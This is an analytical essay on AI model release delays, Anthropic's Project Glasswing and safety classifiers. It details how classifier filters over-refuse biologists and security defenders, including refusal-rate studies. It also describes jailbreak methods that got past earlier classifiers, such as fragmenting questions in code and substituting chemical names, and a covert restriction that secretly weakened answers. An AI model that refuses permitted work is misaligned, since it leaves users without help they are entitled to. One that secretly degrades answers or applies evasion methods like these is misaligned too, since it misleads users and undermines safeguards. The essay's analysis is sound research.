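The 2019 report supports Brundage's account of the motive, though he helped write it. The fears it describes, of fake news and spam, don't depend on any sudden leap. He is also right that demanding proof is a mistake when a precaution sacrifices little. But anyone with $50,000 to $100,000 could copy GPT-2, so withholding it prevented very little of the harm. That is a better argument against the delay than the absence of a disaster afterwards.

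### Waiting while rivals release

OpenAI had little business to lose in 2019. A few years later, a company that waited could lose the lead in a new market.

Google announced LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021 but did not release it to the general public, apart from a limited trial in 2022. The company worried that such systems give false or offensive answers, and that this would damage a business that people rely on for accurate ones. Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google hurried to respond with Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. That loss reflects a botched launch as well as a late one,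 so it is a poor measure of how much the delay hurt Google.

Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, when ChatGPT was already widely known, the company said that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it was releasing Claude now that the gap between Claude and public systems had narrowed.

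The two companies' restraint may have delayed the public release of chatbots, but it did not prevent it. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the rush that followed ChatGPT might have begun several months earlier. Nobody can say how much good the delay did. The commercial damage to Anthropic was not permanent. The Information reported that Anthropic's annualised sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and that it was closing in on OpenAI.

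### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic again held back a model, this time with much stronger evidence. It announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

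Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples that outsiders could check. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. It also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a computer. The programs' maintainers had already fixed these flaws. For many flaws still open to attack, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it had found without revealing it now.

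These results bear much more directly on harm than anything OpenAI measured in 2019. The Cornell studies showed that people found GPT-2's articles believable, which is far from showing that anyone could swing an election with them. Anthropic tested whether its models could produce working attacks on software. In one test with flaws in the Firefox browser, its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, according to The Decoder, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

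Most of these figures come from Anthropic, but there was outside support. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* notes that the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The programmer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he expected that the caution was justified here.

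### Who went without access

Glasswing began with 11 outside partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Everyone else had to rely on weaker models. Large American banks got access first, and European banks were still waiting in late April, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). In mid-May, Payment Expert (2026) reported that European banks feared knowing less about their own weaknesses than their American competitors did. OpenAI saw an opportunity, and George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs its work with governments, wrote to the European Commission to offer help. Regulators had a similar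 problem. The British institute could test the model and act on the results, but EU officials would not say whether they had access.

The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access, citing security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of that number.

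*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested in 2021 that a neutral board, not the developer, should decide who gets early access. One reason was that testers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results. Glasswing had no such board. Anthropic chose the partners, some of which were also its suppliers, investors or competitors, and the White House had a say in how many more could join.

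### Safety or computing costs

Some critics thought that Anthropic withheld Mythos because it could not afford to run it for everyone. Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI told investors the same, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in the claim. Better evidence came from a draft blog post that Anthropic accidentally published before the announcement, in which it called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and wrote that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". The Information reported this when Anthropic's servers already had trouble meeting demand.

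Anthropic said on May 1 that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But it was responding to doubts about adding more organisations to Glasswing, and a company might easily have enough capacity for a few hundred customers but not for millions.

On June 9, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. The two share one underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), but Fable 5 has filters that redirect risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic told Nolan that it had become more confident in its safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

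In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complains that a model too dangerous to release in April was on sale in June with some guardrails tacked on. The timing does look awkward. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 a week later. It had also just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic had said in April that it meant to release models of this class once it had filters to block their most dangerous outputs, so releasing one with filters did not reverse its position.

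Prices also fit the critics' explanation. Partners who had used up their free credits were to pay $25 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) that they fed into Mythos Preview. Fable 5 cost $10 for the same amount. Prices don't directly show what a model costs to run, but a 60% drop is what one would expect if Anthropic had made the model cheaper to run before offering it to everyone. The two motives are compatible. A company that can't yet serve a model to the public gives up less by withholding it, but that doesn't make the danger any less real.

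### How soon others could catch up

Anthropic's delay was useful only while attackers had nothing as good as Mythos Preview. Two security companies tested how far ahead the model was, and at first they seemed to disagree.

AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding software flaws, gave small, cheap models the pieces of code containing the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the models recovered much of the same analysis. All eight models AISLE tested spotted one of the showcased flaws, in the operating system FreeBSD, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

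Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, gave models the whole file instead. On the FreeBSD flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function in seven of eight attempts, though only after a wrong first answer. GPT-5.4 found it in two of eight, and the best open model in one. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* shows that all three leading closed models Semgrep tested identified the problem when given only that function.

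Recognising a flaw in a few lines of code is much easier than finding it in a large program. Turning the flaw into a working attack is harder still, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that AISLE's researchers accept this may require a model like Mythos. Mythos Preview had a lead in April 2026, but a smaller one than the announcement suggested.

Mythos Preview was also harder to copy than GPT-2. OpenAI had described GPT-2's method and released the smaller versions, so a well-funded student could reproduce the full model. Copying Mythos Preview meant training one of the world's most advanced models, which very few companies could do. Anthropic still expected many of those companies to do it within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that a comparable open-weight model could also end Anthropic's lead.

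### Repairs during the delay

OpenAI could do little with its nine months except study the problem, because no software update can make readers less gullible. Developers can fix flaws in software, however, and once users install a fix, an attacker with an equally good model can no longer exploit that flaw. The strongest case for withholding Mythos Preview was that it gave people time to fix flaws and install the fixes.

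Glasswing's members did best with their own software. In its May 22 update, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. For most other partners, the update covers what they found but not how much of it they fixed.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those and found that about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Across all severities, it had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97, according to the Cloud Security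 Alliance, an industry association. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

Anthropic pointed out that maintainers customarily get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, that they sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and that they were already overloaded. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost nothing had been fixed and objected to Anthropic withholding the details while asking for trust.

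By autumn, the 90 days had passed for all the spring reports, and the numbers had barely improved. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public list of open-source flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the list showed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes on November 2, only 15 more fixes than on September 8. More than 1,600 findings were duplicates, some probably because other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

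Fixing 217 of 37,966 findings, about 0.6%, makes the programme look less effective than it was. Most of the findings had never reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000. By Garrity's count, Anthropic had reported about 5,100 genuine flaws, and maintainers had fixed roughly 4% of them. The list also misses some repairs, including those partners made in their own products. Garrity found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known software flaws, about twice as many as the list marks as fixed.

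Anthropic has since begun letting maintainers who ask do the checking themselves, and has sent them nearly 5,000 unverified reports. The early results are discouraging. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 25 of them by early November. Nineteen were not security flaws, and the other six were minor.

Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and thinks this undermines claims of danger. The figure is weak evidence either way, because attackers have less reason to exploit a flaw that a maintainer fixed before the public heard of it, and because the catalogue omits thousands of findings not yet published.

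When Fable 5 went on sale in June, maintainers of open-source software had fixed between 97 and 202 of the flaws on Anthropic's list. Holding the model back longer would not have helped them much unless more people had been available to make repairs. At the autumn rate of 15 fixes in eight weeks, the flaws Anthropic had already reported would take about fifty years to fix. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, they would take five years, and Anthropic expected its rivals to catch up in one year.

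## Filters that block legitimate requests

Anthropic stopped withholding its Mythos-class models from the public in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 behind a set of filters. Filters let most people use a model before its developer has worked out how to make every part of it safe. The drawback is over-refusal, where the system turns down legitimate requests and the people who sent them have to use something weaker or go without.

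### How a model comes to refuse

A developer can train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests by showing it many examples paired with refusals. The model learns to refuse similar requests, but sometimes it relies on a superficial similarity, such as a shared word. A model that has learned not to help people kill may also refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a process, which means stopping a program.

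Users can also get past a trained model's refusals with certain wording, called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put together 5,681 jailbreaks that asked one of Anthropic's models for help with chemical weapons. Training alone stopped 14% of them, and adding safety classifiers raised that to 95%.

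A safety classifier scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks any request that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. On a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.9 blocks only requests the classifier rates as almost certainly harmful, while a threshold of 0.3 blocks many more. Anthropic's 2025 system used two classifiers. One scored the user's request, and the other repeatedly scored the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop a reply before it was finished.

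A developer that worries more about missing an attack than about annoying customers can add a safety margin by deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) sorts requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless but close to the line, and clearly harmless. The company intends to block the first two and treats the third as its safety margin. A virologist's legitimate question usually falls into the dual-use group, so blocking it is an over-refusal from the virologist's point of view, but the filter has worked correctly by Anthropic's definition.

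### A thousand harmless requests for each harmful one

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate safety classifier flags will be harmless. OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's text has the same problem when generated text is rare. Suppose that ten requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will block about 10 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. To block only one harmless request for each harmful one, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.001%, or one in 100,000 harmless requests.

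A filter that wrongly blocks 1,000 legitimate requests for every harmful one it catches can still be worth using. If each wrong block costs the sender the equivalent of $1, catching one harmful request costs $1,000. Suppose each harmful request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster, and blocking it removes that chance. Each catch then saves $1 million on average, a thousand times its cost. But if the blocked users are drug developers who each lose $500 worth of work, each catch costs about $500,000. The filter is then no longer worthwhile if the chance of disaster is one in ten million, because each catch saves only $100,000 on average. Nobody knows the real chance, so the cost of each wrong block matters a good deal.

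Wrongly blocked requests are also concentrated in certain fields. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of requests on average could block toxicologists throughout the day without ever affecting poets. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers began testing for over-refusal systematically in 2023, when Röttger and colleagues published XSTest. It has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as the one about killing a process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that refused nothing would otherwise get a perfect score. In 2024 Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 machine-generated prompts that are also harmless but look dangerous.

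Developers can use such tests to set thresholds as well as compare models. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. These limits included at most five percentage points of extra refusals on OR-Bench and at most half a point on a public collection of real conversations.

The prompts in these benchmarks are deliberately misleading, so a model's score is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet a refusal. Developers measure that by counting refusals in real traffic. Another measure became possible in 2026, when Anthropic began selling the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reports that the public version scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, while Mythos 5.1, the restricted version, scored 60.9%. When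 a task set off a filter, the public version handed it to an older model, so the filters probably account for most of the gap. The scores don't show which tasks set off the filters, and Anthropic may have meant to block some of them.

### How far better classifiers can help

The first classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested were very hard to get past, but they refused too much to be practical. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours attacking them, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and the one apparent success exploited a fault in how Anthropic had installed the system. But the classifiers would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website.

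Sharma and colleagues then built a better version by basing it on a smaller model, writing a much longer list of permitted topics and resetting the thresholds. When it covered only chemical weapons, it raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With the original rules, which also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The researchers tested the improved versions automatically, without another contest against human attackers, so the 4,700 hours of failed attacks are evidence only for the version that refused 44%.

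*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a successor and showed how attackers got past the older design. Some scattered a dangerous question in fragments through a long piece of code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model answer in riddles or replace the names of chemicals with food flavourings, which looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. The new system therefore scores each answer together with the question.

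The filter checks in two stages to save money. The first is a probe, a very simple classifier that costs almost nothing to run because it reads internal signals the model already computes while writing. Only conversations that the probe flags go to a more expensive classifier. The first stage can therefore be oversensitive without annoying anyone, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

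On real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. In the worked example, a 0.05% false-positive rate would mean blocking about 50 harmless requests, instead of 1,000, for each harmful one. People attacked the system for more than 1,700 hours without finding a jailbreak that drew full answers to all eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues also report a 40-fold reduction in computing, but that compares the final system with an earlier design from the same project that needed more computing. Their figures imply a reduction of about 27-fold compared with the older type of filter.

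A better classifier can therefore reduce refusals and improve protection at the same time, so a developer doesn't always have to choose between them. But these low rates are for filters that target only detailed help with weapons of mass destruction. When a developer blocks a whole subject, legitimate users will lose access even if the classifier is almost perfect.

### Stronger safeguards before anyone knew they were needed

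Anthropic first put classifiers of this kind on a new flagship model in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. They were part of AI Safety Level 3, a package of protections in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is an if-then commitment to adopt specified safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of ability. The threshold for this package was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

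Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do that, but could not rule it out. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from anything they had tried before. Anthropic's policy also required the stronger protections unless the company could show that a model was well below the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Anthropic also acted early because it wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice with them.

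Anthropic at first limited the classifiers to biological weapons and designed them to block long, detailed assistance rather than single facts that anyone can look up. It expected some false positives. It offered exemptions to customers whose organisations it had checked, and reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

Nine months later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provided evidence about the danger itself. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a real laboratory, without instruction, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with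 the safety classifiers switched off.

The study mainly measured how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models helped most with growing cells. In that task, 68.8% of people with them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The models did badly at helping with DNA assembly, often naming the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

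The classifiers were off during the trial, so they can't be the reason the models made so little difference. The preparedness paradox, which undermines most evidence about precautions, therefore doesn't apply here. The participants also resembled the people Anthropic's policy describes, since most were undergraduates and about four in five studied science or engineering.

The trial is weaker evidence than its headline result suggests, though, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered people's chances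 of success or more than doubled them. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but the participants had only four hours of training in using AI and no expert to help them. The trial was not designed to test what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

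For novices, then, the May 2025 safeguards probably came before the danger did, but that doesn't make them a mistake. The trial began a month after the decision, so Anthropic could not have used its results. Because the safeguards were narrow and easy to remove, even a low probability of danger would have justified them. The trial doesn't rule out a 2.6-fold improvement, so it can't show that the real probability was too low to justify them.

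### Almost all of biology

By June 2026 Anthropic no longer trusted a narrow filter. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, it said that it was now worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research, and that its models had become much better at real scientific work. As an example, it described a test of predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models beat sophisticated models built for working with proteins, despite having no special training for the task, and the same ability might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

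The threat had changed since 2025, so the trial with novices has little bearing on this decision. The more relevant question is how much Fable 5 would help someone who already has laboratory skills. In August Anthropic said that, by its own assessment, the model could give a malicious user significant help not available elsewhere.

Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked", as it said two months later. It blocked most chemistry queries too. The system sent each blocked request to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic calls this rerouting a fallback.

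Complaints began at once, and the day after the launch The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The improvements Anthropic later announced show that the filter had been blocking requests from people who wanted to understand a symptom or a laboratory result, students learning biology, and doctors and nurses with clinical questions.

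A fallback is much better for users than a flat refusal, because Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's best public model until that week. But Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes some awkward effects. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even when nothing in the user's question would. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the old request may then trigger the filter again. As of September 2026, Anthropic also charged for requests that its biology classifier blocked before the model wrote anything, and charged separately for the replacement answer. It explained that free refusals would make coordinated attacks on the filters cheaper.

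### How much traffic the filters affected

In June, Anthropic announced that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers fallbacks of every kind, including those for cybersecurity. The same month, Goldman reported an Anthropic estimate of about 0.03% of traffic, which covers only a separate restriction on AI research.

Neither figure shows how much the filters affected biologists. If 2% of sessions involved biology and the filters caught every one, the share of all sessions caught could still be below 5%.

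A session is also a poor unit for comparing users. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that a session can be little more than a single question in a chat window, or an eight-hour job that the model carries out by itself. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of setting off a filter, independently of the others. A five-step chat then has a 0.5% chance of at least one fallback, and a 200-step job has an 18% chance. The consequences can be worse for customers who connect their own software to the model, because their requests stop unless they have set up a fallback.

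### The restriction that users could not see

Unlike Fable 5's other restrictions, the one on AI research let the model answer but made the answer worse, without telling the user. It applied when the system detected a request about building the most advanced AI models, such as help with the infrastructure for training them.

Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page document about its abilities and safety tests. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, lists the methods named in the card. The system could alter the user's prompt, add numbers (a steering vector) to the model's internal signals to push its behaviour in some direction, or apply a small amount of extra training. Anthropic argued that enforcing the restriction this way would avoid helping the developers most likely to break its terms.

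Researchers noticed the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who had estimated in 2019 what it would cost to replicate GPT-2, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, pointed out that scientists who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease might get worse help without knowing it.

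Anthropic apologised the next day, and a spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff". The company kept the restriction but made it visible, so these requests now lead to a refusal or a fallback, like those for biology. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifier.

Secrecy had added harm that the 0.03% figure doesn't measure. Users who don't know that an answer was deliberately weakened may trust it and build on it, whereas a visible fallback lets them rephrase the question, use another model or complain. Anthropic uses those complaints to correct its filters. People outside the 0.03% also had reason to doubt their results, because they couldn't be sure that the restriction hadn't affected them. Hiding it did have a purpose, because attackers who can see a block can keep trying until they get past it. But the same is true of blocks on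 bioweapons requests, and Anthropic had chosen to tell users about those.

The Batch also objects on competitive grounds, comparing the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build rival products. Anthropic loses some customers by filtering requests about bioweapons, but a filter on AI development may protect its lead. Outsiders therefore have more reason to ask for evidence that the danger requires the AI development filter.

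### The August correction

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had narrowed the biology filter. It had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from and described harmless uses in detail. It then asked experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

Anthropic's August announcement applied the 85% figure to biology-related fallbacks in general, and Constantin (2026) reported it the same way in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In September, Anthropic described it more narrowly, as an 85% drop in how often the filter fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both statements could be true if most of the blocked requests were elementary ones. But given the later wording, working biologists should not expect 85% fewer interruptions.

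Little had changed for them. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company gave examples of why legitimate requests are hard to separate from dangerous ones. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse.

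By August, blocked biology requests at least went to a better model, the newer Opus 5, so users lost less from each fallback than they had in June.

### The alternative of waiting

Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that it would otherwise have held back the whole model for weeks or months while it built a better filter. If those were the only two choices, releasing the model with the broad filter was clearly better for users. Biologists would have waited for Fable 5's help with biology either way, and everyone else got the model about two months sooner, apart from an emergency suspension in June.

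Releasing Fable 5 with cybersecurity filters carried a risk that waiting would have avoided, because outsiders cannot jailbreak an unreleased model. Before the launch, more than 1,000 hours of paid attacks on the filters had produced no universal jailbreak, but the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. A wide safety margin partly offsets this risk, because capable attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and a filter that blocks only what looks dangerous will miss some of them.

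That argument justifies a margin around virology much better than it justifies blocking questions about blood tests. Anthropic could also have written the exemptions for everyday medicine and schoolwork before the launch. Sharma and colleagues had already concluded in early 2025 that describing permitted topics is essential for limiting over-refusal. Anthropic admitted in June that it had prioritized a quick release over precise filters. Judging by how long the correction took, writing the exemptions first might have delayed the launch by several weeks, unless the company had started on them earlier.

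The launch filter was therefore miscalibrated, and Anthropic knew this when it chose the filter. The company corrected most of the error for the general public in 59 days. It is harder to say whether the remaining restrictions on researchers are too broad, because their requests overlap with those of someone making a weapon.

### Trusted access for biologists

Trusted access deals with that overlap by checking the person who asks, and gives verified users capabilities that are closed to the general public.

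Vetting changes the earlier arithmetic because harmful requests are rarer among vetted users. Suppose verified researchers send one harmful request in ten million instead of ten in a million. The same filter would then block about 100,000 harmless requests from them for each harmful one it caught. It makes sense to loosen the filter for this group and keep it strict for everyone else.

Anthropic had offered a few exemptions of this kind since May 2025. When it launched Fable 5, it promised some biomedical researchers access to the unfiltered biology abilities "in the coming weeks", starting with a small number. The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program took longer to reach most of them. By September Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, but access to Mythos 5.1 was still limited to organisations in the United States. By November it had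 expanded the programme and was inviting applications from biomedical research organisations, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public version kept its strong biology filter.

The slow start mattered because other scientists had no equivalent. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (late August 2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to researchers around the world. For a virologist who took one, Fable 5 would still have passed most virology questions to a weaker model.

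Vetting also favours applicants who can easily document their work. The programme is for organisations, and a university or drug company can do this far more easily than a student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a country that the US government distrusts. Vetting is an imperfect safeguard, because a respectable organisation can employ a dangerous person and an attacker can steal a login. Some filters therefore still apply to participants, though Anthropic has adjusted them for professional research.

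More scientists will need this kind of access as cheaper models improve. Claude Opus 5 has no fallback for biology because Anthropic judged it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that worry the company most. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is better at biology, so Anthropic gave it filters similar to Fable 5's, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. When a toxicologist without verified access asks Opus 5.5 a dual-use question, the system sends the question to Opus 5.

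## When filters block the people defending computer systems

A toxicologist whose question goes to a weaker model loses some time or gets a poorer answer. Someone investigating a computer break-in may have less time to spare, because the intruder could still be inside the network. Investigators also need help with material that safety classifiers tend to block, such as attack code, stolen passwords and the intruder's commands.

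### The same request from either side

Much security work is dual-use. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to scan a private program for common security flaws, which could help the program's owner or a thief. Virology is also dual-use, but few people need detailed help with it, while every organisation with a network needs someone to defend it.

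A user's stated purpose is a poor guide to whether a model should help, because the model can't check it. Linder and colleagues asked three leading models to search cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, download them and delete the activity logs. All three refused when the request had one introduction and complied when it had another. Linder and colleagues prefer to judge a request by its content, weighing how far the answer would advance an attack and how harmful that attack could be against how much the answer would help defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. They acknowledge that an attacker can get around this by splitting the work into small, harmless-looking requests.

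Attackers can also avoid the filters by using an open-weight model and training away its refusals. Defenders could do the same, but many work for organisations that decide which tools they may use. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* is named for the time that defenders lose to refusals, and it argues that their adversaries lose none. That is true only of attackers who don't use filtered models.

Anthropic knowingly accepted that its filters would block some defenders. When it re-released Claude Fable 5 on June 30, 2026, after the government had suspended it, the company said it had given the security classifiers a safety margin too. The Stack quoted its statement that "a request has to look very clearly safe" to get through.

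### Prompts from a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of how often models refuse defenders. It uses 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. All the students had permission to do this work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%.

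| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With a security-sensitive term, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such a term | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
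| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused prompts with sensitive terms 2.72 times as often as prompts without them, but they were responding to more than those words. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals fairly well from a numerical summary of a prompt's meaning, but hardly better than chance from the sensitive terms and statements of authorization alone. The models seem to have refused whatever resembled an attack, as much defensive work does.

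Requests that included "I'm on the blue team", the usual name for the defenders, were refused more often. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such a statement marks a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to treat it as suspicious because attackers make the same claim. Students may also have explained themselves mainly when their request looked bad. To test this, the researchers removed the statements and kept the technical requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, since a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on a second try.

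One of the rewritten prompts shows why refusing can be reasonable. A student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a competition team. Llama refused, but when the researchers reworded the request to leave out the competition, it explained how to build the program. An attacker could use the same program, and the model couldn't tell from either version who was asking.

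The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Campbell and colleagues used a program that counted a response as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including "potentially malicious". A helpful answer about malware could easily contain that phrase, so the program probably overcounted refusals for malware analysis and for prompts with sensitive terms. Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and classed 35% as refusals, while the program classed 50% of the same responses as refusals. Some groups of prompts were also small. The published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained a sensitive term, and that only about ten of those also stated authorization. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, comes from those ten or so prompts.

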